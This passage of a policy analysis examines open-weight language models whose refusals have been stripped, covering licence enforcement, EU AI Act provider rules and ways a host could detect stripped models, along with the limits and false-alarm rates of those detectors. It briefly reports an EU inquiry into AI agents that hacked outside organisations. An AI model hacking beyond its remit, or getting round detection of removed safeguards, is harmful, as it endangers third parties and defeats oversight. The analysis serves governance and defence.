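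US courts might refuse to enforce even a clear agreement. Contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "pre-empts", state-law claims to rights equivalent to copyright. Pre-emption can apply even if copyright does not protect the material, since otherwise a company could use a contract to control what Congress chose to leave unprotected.

Courts disagree about when copyright law pre-empts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and so is not pre-empted, and many courts follow it. In 2022, the Second Circuit held that copyright law did pre-empt a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. A federal judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), objecting that a company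 could use standard terms to impose a private copyright system on hundreds of millions of users.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to survive more often than bans on building a competing model. A term against fraud concerns what someone does with a model, while a term against competition mostly controls copying. A ban on removing safeguards resembles both, because it is meant for safety but forbids making an altered version, and copyright law already reserves adaptations of a protected work for its owner. The ban on A's removal of safeguards may therefore be easier to challenge than the ban on C's crime. A developer who sued outside the United States would not face this doctrine, but would still have to prove that A had agreed to the licence.

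Laws against breaking digital locks and against hacking, which developers might also turn to, do not fit someone who removes a model's refusals. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails is not "circumvention" under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal hacking law applies to people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them, but someone who modifies an open-weight model already has all of the weights, because the developer published them.

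### Later recipients and the developer's loss

B downloaded the model from A's page and never dealt with the developer. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so the developer's terms bind B only if A passed them on and B accepted them. Llama's licence has required people to pass on the agreement since Llama 2, but someone who has already broken the ban on removing safeguards may ignore that duty too. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. If A left out the terms, the developer could sue A but would still have no contract with B.

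US courts have sometimes allowed a software licence's terms to bind later users of the software. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help AI developers, because such terms attach to property and a developer may have no property rights in the weights.

Only the developer could normally sue A for breaking the licence, and it would have trouble proving a loss. The developer gave the model away, so A did not cost it a sale. It might claim that the stripped version damaged its reputation, but it would have to put a figure on the damage. A court could order A to stop sharing the model, but that would not affect copies others already had. The passer-by injured in C's bombing has a much clearer loss but is not a party to the licence. People outside a contract generally cannot enforce it unless the parties intended to give them that right.

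Copyright would solve several of these problems. A US copyright owner who registers a work in time can claim damages set by statute without proving a loss, and can ask a platform to take down infringing copies. A developer who sends such a request without owning a copyright gives the uploader grounds to contest it.

Developers also have reasons not to sue to enforce their terms. Many trained their models on data from websites whose terms forbid such use, and a ruling that terms like these are binding could hurt them in other cases. Suing a modifier could also annoy the people whose variants help make a model popular. Google, for example, advertises the more than 100,000 variants that people have made of its Gemma models.

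No developer appears to have sued anyone over a model with its safeguards removed, or had such a model taken down for breaking its licence, although some takedown requests may never become public. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over any of its responsible-use terms. The nearest example is from March 2023, when Meta sent copyright takedown requests complaining that people were sharing copies of its first Llama model without permission. Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

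Public authorities have been more active. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make fake intimate images. The case relied on California's unfair competition law, so it did not depend on whether the developers' licences were enforceable.

### What defenders of restrictive licences reply

Chae and colleagues accept many of these criticisms and propose rewriting Apache 2.0 so that it covers models, outputs and training data, replaces the copyright notice with a model card, and attaches the use policy. The new licence would also rest on "intellectual property and other relevant rights" instead of copyright alone. These changes would remove the conflict between the licence and the policy and make it harder for A to claim not to have seen the restrictions. They would not give the developer a property right that the law does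 not recognise, or bind B if A stripped out the terms.

They also argue that a licence can be useful without a lawsuit. A platform could make people acknowledge the restrictions before downloading, users could report breaches, and the platform could remove models that people repeatedly misuse. This is their most persuasive reply, because a platform can act under its own rules even if no court would enforce the developer's licence. However, the restrictions' effectiveness would then depend on how far the platform chose to enforce them.

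People may obey a licence that they could safely ignore. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it. Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to comply to avoid expensive litigation. But these effects are strongest on cautious users with something to lose, such as a hospital whose lawyers will read the Llama licence before its staff change the model. An anonymous modifier may never open the licence.

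The same caution can discourage useful research. Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for good-faith researchers, so tampering tests like the Waterloo and FAR.AI team's would violate it.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, because voters can hold legislatures to account. They concede that private terms have one advantage in the United States. The First Amendment prevents the government from banning much hateful or false speech, but it does not stop a company from forbidding users to produce it with its model. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the company to choose the rules.

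### How often people keep to the terms

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what they call licence drift, the loss of licence obligations as datasets become models and models become parts of applications. They collected records of about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025, chose 9,112 popular ones, and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. They kept the repositories whose code ran one of the models, about 136,000 in all, and compared their licences with those of the models.

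Researchers judged that 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) broke the model's licence. In 85% of these violations, the model had a licence written for machine learning, such as RAIL or Llama's, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications built on such models kept the same kind of licence.

The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues interpreted machine-learning licences as requiring applications to carry the original terms. When they instead applied the compatibility rules from a European Commission licensing tool designed for conventional software, the rate fell to 3.2%. They argue that these rules miss restrictions specific to AI, which is probably right, but their own method may overcount violations. A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face to the user's computer does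 not itself distribute the weights, and its author can often choose any licence for the code.

The study is better evidence that programmers overlook AI licences than that they use models in forbidden ways. According to the study, choosing a different licence for the application would fix 86% of the violations. The study also tracks applications on GitHub rather than copies of weights like B's. Nobody seems to have measured how often people who re-share models with their safeguards removed pass on the original terms.

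### The A, B and C case under two licences

In the original example, the developer used a permissive licence. If it was Apache 2.0, A was free to remove the refusals. A had to include the licence, keep the developer's notices and state that the files had changed, and B had to do the same. Neither promised to prevent crime, and C's bombing did not break the licence. If A left out a required notice, the developer could complain about that but not about the missing safeguards.

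Now suppose the developer used terms like Llama 3.2's and A clicked to accept them. A broke the contract by removing the refusals, even before anyone asked the model for help with a crime. The developer could end A's licence and demand that A delete the model, but that would not remove B's copy.

If B had to accept the developer's terms before downloading from A's page, the developer could argue that B broke them too, because the policy also forbids helping others to get round the safety measures. If A left the terms out, B has no contract to break. The developer would then have a claim against B only if it persuaded a court that copyright protects the weights. If the court agreed, both uploads would infringe copyright, and the developer could ask the platform to remove them. The same reasoning applies to C, although a claim for breach of licence would matter little compared with a possible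 prison sentence for a bombing.

The restrictive licence might still help the passer-by's negligence claim against A. The passer-by could not sue for breach of the licence, but could show the jury that A had accepted a term against removing the safeguards and removed them anyway. That would make it harder for A to deny knowing about the risk. Under Apache 2.0, the passer-by would have no such term to show.

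## Whether the EU AI Act treats a modifier as a provider

A licence binds only the people who accept it, but the EU AI Act applies to anyone who counts as the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they live. If A became the provider of the stripped model, A would have duties under the Act even if the original developer did not object to the change.

The Act does not specify when changing a model makes someone its provider. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, A is almost certainly not a provider. The answer is less clear for someone who removes the safeguards from one of the most powerful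 models.

### What a provider must do

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Article 53 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
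- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a model to refuse any request.

Article 55's safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models to the class. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

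To estimate training compute, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb applied earlier to California's SB 53 (6 × parameters × training tokens). If the original developer in the hypothetical case trained its 32-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, a figure the Commission gives for two much smaller models, training took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That makes the model general-purpose but leaves it below the systemic-risk threshold, which a model trained on the same amount of data would reach at about 46 billion parameters. Unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, its developer must meet the ordinary duties but is not required by Article 55 to prepare for someone like A.

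### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to produce the two kinds of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must not charge for the model. The European Commission treats some indirect arrangements as charging, such as offering a model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. Optional paid services alongside a free download do not count as charging, so a modifier who took paid commissions could still qualify.

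A model can lose the exemption if its licence restricts use. The Commission's examples include limiting a model to non-commercial use and requiring a separate licence once a service has a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do for the largest companies. The guidelines are less consistent about safety restrictions. Paragraph 80 allows hardly any limits on use beyond requirements to credit the author and share on similar terms. Paragraph 84, however, allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

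The Commission expects an open-source licence to let anyone alter the model freely, and paragraph 84 makes an exception only for restrictions on use. A narrow ban on using a model for terrorism could fit within that exception. A ban on removing safeguards, like the one in Llama 3.2's policy, is harder to defend because it restricts changes to the model.

A developer that forbids people to remove its model's safeguards may therefore have to do more paperwork than one that allows it. The extra work would be small for a company of Meta's size, and there would be none for a model with systemic risk, since its developer can't use the exemption anyway. But the rule slightly discourages smaller developers from including a term that is meant to promote safety.

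### The one-third test

The European Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model as an indicator of such a change.

Some modifiers cannot find out or estimate the original figure. For them, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. Suppose A removed the refusals with further training on 10 million tokens:

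| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original | 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Main threshold | One third of the original's training | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold | One third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| A's modification | 6 × 32 billion × 10 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |

A's modification is 1.2 million times too small to reach the main threshold and about 17,000 times too small to reach the fallback. A would need to train the model on 12 trillion tokens to reach the main threshold and about 174 billion to reach the fallback. The formula is approximate, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but an error of that size would still leave A far below both thresholds.

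B is even further from the threshold because compressing a model in the usual way involves no training. When the original developer compresses its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

The Commission chose compute partly because modifiers can estimate it easily. A relative threshold also treats models of different sizes alike, since the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A modification that reached a third of the original compute would probably use a lot of new data, which the documentation and copyright duties are meant to cover. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

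Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether successive modifications count together. This matters little for A, who could repeat the same change a million times and still stay below the threshold.

If A became a provider, Recital 109 of the Act would limit A's duties to the modification. A would not have to document how the original developer trained the model, and A's copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data A added.

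An open licence would reduce A's duties further, because the exemption removes the documentation requirements. A would have to summarise the new training data but would not have to give the authorities a technical account of the change. The exemption still requires A to publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations. That arguably includes the missing refusals, but the guidelines do not mention them. Even as a provider, A might therefore disclose less than the label proposed earlier would require.

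### Whether removing refusals changes systemic risk

The European Commission's answers to common questions are the strongest evidence that the Act does not treat modifiers like A as providers. The Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as using more than a third of the original compute. The page still included this test in April 2026, and a modifier who relied on it could fairly object to a fine.

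The test in the guidelines is whether a modification changes the model significantly, and compute is only an indicator of that. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, likewise calls the compute threshold a rule of thumb, and Orrick notes that other factors could also make a change significant. Since the guidelines list systemic risk separately from capabilities, a modification could in principle count as significant if it made a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

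The Commission's preliminary version of April 2025 gave systemic risk a larger role. It suggested that modifying a systemic-risk model should bring the extra duties only if that risk changed significantly, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Removing the refusals looks like such a change. In the invented label shown earlier, the original refused 176 of 200 harmful requests and A's version refused 18.

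This reading probably still does not apply to A. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and A's model is below the threshold at which the Act presumes those capabilities. If the original model had no systemic risk, A had none to increase. The argument matters for someone who removes the safeguards from a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

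Such a modifier could reply that refusals do not affect systemic risk as the Act uses the term. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk class, because it considers that the model still poses the risk. The modifier would argue that if safeguards cannot take a model out of the class, removing them cannot count as a change in systemic risk either.

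But the Commission's rule about safeguards only determines which models belong in the class. The test for modifiers is how much the risk has changed. Article 55 requires developers to reduce that risk, so a modifier who undoes their work has increased it.

A better objection starts from the Commission's justification for its threshold, which is partly that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. Developers can easily foresee that people will remove refusals, so on this reasoning the risk belongs in the original developer's assessment under Article 55. But developers can't make refusals permanent, so an assessment doesn't solve the problem that Williams and colleagues identify, which is that people who compromise a model's safety features can make the rules on its developer ineffective.

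On the Act's wording alone, someone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model has a good chance of counting as its provider. In practice, the Commission is unlikely to pursue that person while its own website indicates that they are not a provider.

If the Act treated a modifier as the provider of a model with systemic risk, the modifier would have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including its rules on reporting incidents and protecting the model against theft. A start-up that runs the model on its own servers could do this. But an individual who has published the weights cannot see what happens on other people's computers, and protecting the file from theft has little point once anyone can download it. Recital 109 might reduce these duties, but the Commission explains the recital's effect only for documentation, copyright and the training summary.

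### Comparing behaviour instead of compute

Compute measures the effort that went into a modification rather than its effect. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) proposes comparing how the original and modified models behave. The study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not represent the Commission's position.

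One of their methods scores each model's capabilities in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences. Suppose removing the refusals lowers two scores by 0.1 each, for a total difference of 0.2, while the hospital's medical training raises one score by 0.5. The hospital's harmless model would then be closer to counting as new than A's.

The other method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

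κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A result of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than two independent models with the same accuracy.

The invented label can illustrate this if the two possible answers are refusing and complying, and refusing is correct. Assume that the original refused all 18 requests that A's version refused. A's version then complied with all 24 requests that the original complied with, so the models agreed on 42 of the 200, or 21%. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 19%, so κ is about 0.03. When asked for harmful help, the two models behave almost as if they were unrelated. On general-knowledge questions they would probably agree nearly all the time, and κ would be close to 1. The choice of questions could therefore largely determine whether A had made a new model.

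Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because general-purpose models are defined by the breadth of what they can do. That method would probably leave A out. But they acknowledge that a model's "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways, can change and alter the risk even when its capabilities stay the same, as happens when someone removes its refusals. They suggest adding propensities to the comparison, but leave the details to future work.

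The study also leaves policymakers to set the threshold for either method. A regulator would need to decide how different two models must be, which questions to use, and whether a change in refusals should count as much as a change in ability. Testing would also take a hobbyist longer than estimating compute. The study therefore recommends experiments to find out whether simpler measures, such as the amount of training data, can predict how much each common type of modification changes a model.

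Those experiments might well show that compute is a poor guide to the effect of removing something from a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. They also list compression among the changes that can affect behaviour, although compute does not measure it at all.

### When a free upload reaches the EU market

A can be a provider only by also placing the model on the EU market. As with the bans on AI for sexual abuse imagery, this means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. One example the European Commission gives is uploading a model to a public repository for the first time, and it treats the uploader, not the repository's operator, as the provider. The example seems to cover A's upload, but it leaves unclear when giving a model away is a commercial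 activity.

The Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a manual on EU product rules, for general guidance on market placement. Under the Blue Guide, whether a supply is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by hobbyists are, in principle, non-commercial. If A uploaded one model for fun, A would probably be outside the Act on this ground alone.

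Prolific uploaders are a harder case, because an account such as the one with 192 original stripped models is hardly an occasional supplier. An account that also earned money from commissions would look more commercial. A start-up that sells access to a stripped model in Europe clearly places it on the market, but becomes the model's provider only if it also made a significant change to it.

A firm can also become the provider by using a model that was released outside the EU and whose developer clearly excluded its distribution and use in the EU. If the firm builds that model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider, however little it changed the model. A start-up that removed such a model's safeguards and offered it to Europeans as a chatbot could therefore have a provider's duties without coming near the one-third threshold.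 The guidelines do not discuss someone like A, who publishes only the weights and not a product built on them.

Firms that modify a model for internal use generally have no provider duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk, or internal work that affects people's rights or is essential to a service for others. A security company that uses a model with its safeguards removed to test its own network should qualify for the exception, but it might not if it tests its clients' networks.

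### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Under Article 25, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does someone who gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the system's original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. According to CERRE, changes to safeguards, such as replacing guardrails, may affect compliance. A firm that replaced the model inside an approved recruitment tool with A's version might therefore become the tool's provider and have to get it assessed again.

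Article 25 would not make A a provider. A published a general-purpose model, which has no assessed purpose to compare the change with, and Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the definition does not transfer directly to such models. A firm that builds a recruitment tool from A's model becomes a provider because of the tool's purpose, and would become one even if it had used the original model. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed them to late 2027 or 2028.

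### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with little revenue could in theory still face a large fine.

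The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began by asking providers for information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies (*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

The first major test of the rules concerns original developers. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. There is no public sign of a case against anyone for modifying another developer's model.

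The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on models. The shop that chose B's copy without knowing its safeguards had been removed could use them, but the formal right to complain covers breaches by providers of general-purpose models. If neither A nor B is a provider, the AI Office would have little to investigate.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third test. In June 2026 CERRE still cited the July 2025 guidelines for the broader rule that a significant change can make a modifier the provider. The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience or technology requires it. It could then add the deliberate removal of safeguards from a model with systemic risk as a second indicator. This would cover firms that remove safeguards from the most powerful open-weight models and sell access to them, but would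 not affect the hospital or A's 32-billion-parameter model. To cover individuals fairly, the Commission would also have to explain which parts of Article 55 they could realistically follow.

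## Whether a labelling duty can be enforced without reliable detection

Suppose a labelling law covers A, but A ignores it and uploads the stripped model under a neutral name with an empty page. A penalty for omitting the label has little effect unless somebody can find the model. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

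A host could look for the model in four ways:

| Method | What the host needs | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching names and descriptions | The text the uploader wrote | The uploader advertises missing safeguards |
| Testing refusals | Computing power and a set of harmful requests | The model answers requests that most models refuse |
| Comparing weights | A trusted copy of the source model | Someone changed the weights in a way typical of safeguard removal |
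| Inferring lineage | Weights or answers from likely ancestors | The model shares an ancestor with a known model |

### Searching names and descriptions

Searching takes little effort, and both Sokhansanj and 10a Labs relied on it, but it can only find what uploaders write. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, so about a third had no description to search.

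*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, from August 2025, improved on keyword searches by using the links between models. A model's page may name its parent model or training data even if it doesn't mention refusals. If the parent is uncensored, or the data is a known collection of harmful material, the new model is probably uncensored.

The researchers gathered 17,104 language models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and built a network linking them to one another and to 1,309 datasets. They started with 2,436 models whose descriptions made clear whether they were uncensored, as half of them were. They then trained a system to infer whether the rest were uncensored from their descriptions and neighbours in the network, and it identified 11,598 uncensored models.

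In tests on models whose status was known, about 98.9% of the system's flags were correct, and it found about 98.9% of the uncensored models. The figures for keyword matching were 82.6% and 74.2%. The researchers also sent harmful requests to 84 of the flagged models and judged all 84 to be uncensored.

These results are impressive, but they come from models that people describe fairly openly. The known statuses came from the same kind of text that the system uses, so the 98.9% is weak evidence of how it would perform on a model like A's, which has an empty page. The researchers acknowledge that misleading descriptions limit the method. Some false alarms involved models from cautious developers, because the system treated routine warnings about unpredictable output as a sign that a model was uncensored.

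Not all 11,598 models would need a label saying that someone removed their safeguards, because the researchers counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them. The most downloaded model on their list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a developer's own original release.

Only 16.5% of the 11,598 models carried Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag. A host could therefore label many more models than it does now, using only what uploaders have already published.

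### Testing refusals

A host can also test a model by sending it harmful requests, regardless of its description. Messenger (2026) tested 14 public models this way in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, with 20 requests each. The five models whose makers had removed their safeguards or trained them to be uncensored complied with 82% to 100% of the requests. Six of the seven official instruction-tuned releases complied with 5% to 57%, but the seventh complied with 95%.

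The other two were base models, which developers produce in the first stage of training, before they teach a model to refuse. These complied with 75% and 88% of the requests. A host that flagged every model above 70% would have caught all five uncensored models, but three of its eight flags would have been wrong.

A refusal test shows only how a model behaves now. To find out whether it used to behave differently, the host can run the same test on the original model. The invented label shown earlier, for example, records a drop in refusals that is far too large to be chance. But the host has to know which model was the original, and the hospital's medical training could also have weakened refusals by accident.

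A large host could afford the computing power to test every model once, though it would also have to keep up with new uploads. Messenger's refusal tests took two to three minutes per model on one data-centre processor, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. At three minutes each, testing 2.9 million models would take 145,000 hours, or about a month on 200 processors. Larger models would take longer, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* allowed at least ten minutes just to install each model, which would bring the total to more than four months. However, many repositories do not hold language models, so fewer would need testing.

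### Comparing weights with the source model

Some tests measure a model's internal activity instead of checking its answers. Messenger's scan measures how clearly that activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal training usually makes the separation clear, and removing that training often blurs it. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, and its basic version does not need a copy of the original model.

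The scan classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when the thresholds for each model were set using the other 13. One of its four errors was flagging the official release that complied with 95% of harmful requests, which a host might well want to know about. Two others were more serious because the scan passed models that complied with nearly everything. With only 14 models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%.

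Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, got better results by comparing each model with a trusted copy of its source. The method combines a measure of how much of the original's separation between harmful and harmless requests survives with a check on whether the change to the weights follows a single simple pattern. Hurtado tested it on 57 stripped models and 37 with harmless changes, each time setting the threshold without using data from the model family being tested. It caught 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. In the same test set, Messenger's scan caught 35% of the stripped models without access to the original model and 42% with it.

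The weight measurement alone cannot show that someone removed a model's safeguards. It reacted just as strongly when Hurtado put refusals back into a stripped model, so a host that relied on it might accuse someone of removing safeguards they had added. The 37 harmless models included none with strengthened refusals, so the 11% false-alarm rate may be too low. They also included no compressed copies like B's. Even for the kinds of model Hurtado tested, the sample is so small that the true rate could be between 3% and 22%.

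Hurtado presents the method as a way to choose which uploads a person should review, not to reject them automatically, and warns that it is not tamper-proof. The method also requires a genuine copy of the original model, which a host should get from the developer, not the uploader.

### Inferring lineage

Uploaders often don't say which model they started from. The field for this on Hugging Face is optional, and nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that the field was filled in for only 29.6% of 1.92 million models, although some of the rest weren't built from another model.

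Lineage tests are meant to identify a model's parent by its fingerprint, a pattern in the parent's weights or answers that its descendants tend to keep. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with a library of 37 well-known models. This takes about two minutes. In their main test, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

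The tool also works on copies like B's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a compressed copy of one model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For some merged models, the tool can estimate the proportion that came from each source model if the user supplies a list of likely sources. For one merge, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the proportions the maker had published. This could help the shop find out whether a merged model contained A's.

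Other recent studies report similar success on small samples. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) correctly separated related from unrelated models in all 97 comparisons, though these models were tiny by current standards. Their method also sorted ten larger public models correctly, but it can compare only models that have the same number and size of layers.

A test can also look for a model's source using only the model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that a source model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, since models derived from it tend to repeat the same mistakes. Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones. An investigator could use it on a firm that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed but doesn't publish the weights.

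If A did fill in a label, a host might want to check the parent model named on it. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested a method for rejecting false claims of descent. On the Llama 3 family, the method scored 0.977, meaning that a true claim would be ranked above a false one about 98 times in 100.

*AttnDiff* (2026) reports a weaker result. At a setting that missed none of 36 related models, 82% of its matches were correct, which works out to false matches for eight of the 33 unrelated models.

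Developers could make descendants easier to recognise by building a hidden watermark into the weights before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that ordinary changes such as compression and further training can make current watermarks undetectable. It also describes lineage tests as impractical for a whole platform for now, because mapping every model would take millions of comparisons. Checking each upload against a few dozen popular originals is much easier and would cover most of the models people modify.

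### Proving descent and proving removal

A lineage test would give the same result for A's model and the hospital's, since both descend from the same original. It would not show that A removed the refusals or that the hospital left them in place. It might not even show that A changed anything important, because removing refusals can be a small change, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool classed one lightly retrained model as just a compressed copy of its parent.

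Thakur and Khoury's test doesn't show which of two related models came first. If both uploaders denied making the original change, the host would need its own upload records to work out who copied whom. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make. They report only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from another, and the tool gives no firm answer when the evidence is weak.

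To prove that A broke a labelling law, an investigator would need to combine several kinds of evidence. A lineage test could identify the original model, and refusal tests on both versions could show that the safeguards had weakened. Proof that A weakened them deliberately would have to come from other evidence, such as A's messages, the training data A chose, or a request from a paying customer.

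The law could make this easier by giving the uploader notice. Suppose the host sends A and the hospital their test results and asks them to correct their pages within a few days. The hospital can easily change its answer from "not tested" to "weakened". If A continues to state that the safeguards are unchanged, A is knowingly making a false statement, and the investigator no longer has to prove what A intended when changing the weights.

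### False alarms across a whole platform

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if a host ran it on every model, because stripped models are so rare. The following example is illustrative. It assumes that the platform has 2.9 million models and that 12,360 of them are stripped, which is the number of repositories that 10a Labs linked to safeguard removal (178 of those were in fact datasets). The detector catches 95% of stripped models and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

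- Correct flags: 95% of 12,360, or about 11,700
- False alarms: 2% of the other 2,887,640, or about 57,800
- Share of flags that are correct: 11,700 ÷ 69,500, or about 17%

Five out of six flagged uploaders would be innocent. For 90% of flags to be correct, the detector could make only about 1,300 false alarms, a rate of roughly 0.045%. The next table compares this case with two others.

| What the host checks | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
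|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 95% | 2% | 11,700 | 57,800 | 17% |
| Every model, with a far more precise detector | 95% | 0.045% | 11,700 | 1,300 | 90% |
| Every model, at Hurtado's rates | 90% | 11% | 11,100 | 317,600 | 3% |
| Only the 17,727 pages in 10a Labs' search results | 95% | 2% | 11,700 | 107 | 99% |

No published test comes close to showing a false-alarm rate as low as 0.045%. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 comparisons, but that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.045%, a tester would have to run it on about 6,600 harmless models without a false alarm.

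Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging a model could reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless models, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.04% would be flagged by both. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap. Merged models, for instance, had a higher false-alarm rate than ordinary retrained ones in Hurtado's sample, and another test might also wrongly flag them more often.

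In the last row of the table, a search first removes nearly all the harmless models, but it finds only stripped models whose uploaders revealed that they were stripped. A's model would not be among the 17,727. The assumed total of 12,360 also leaves out every stripped model that the search missed. If the true number were twice as high, about 29% of the flags in the first row would be correct.

A 17% success rate could still be good enough for choosing which models a person should review, but it is not good enough for deleting models or fining people automatically. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing all 69,500 flags would take about 11,600 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people.

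### What happens when nobody checks

Open-source licences already require people who pass on a model to include the licence text, but this disclosure duty is rarely enforced. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* looked for licence files in 6,664 models used to build applications and found none in 93.4% of them. Only 18.4% lacked a README, the file that describes the model.

The 93.4% figure is not the share of people who broke the rules, because some of these uploaders will have named a licence on the page without copying its text, and a developer releasing its own model is not bound by its own licence. But the gap between the two files suggests that uploaders write what other users will read and leave out legal text that nobody asks for. Accuracy is a problem too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field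 missing or wrong.

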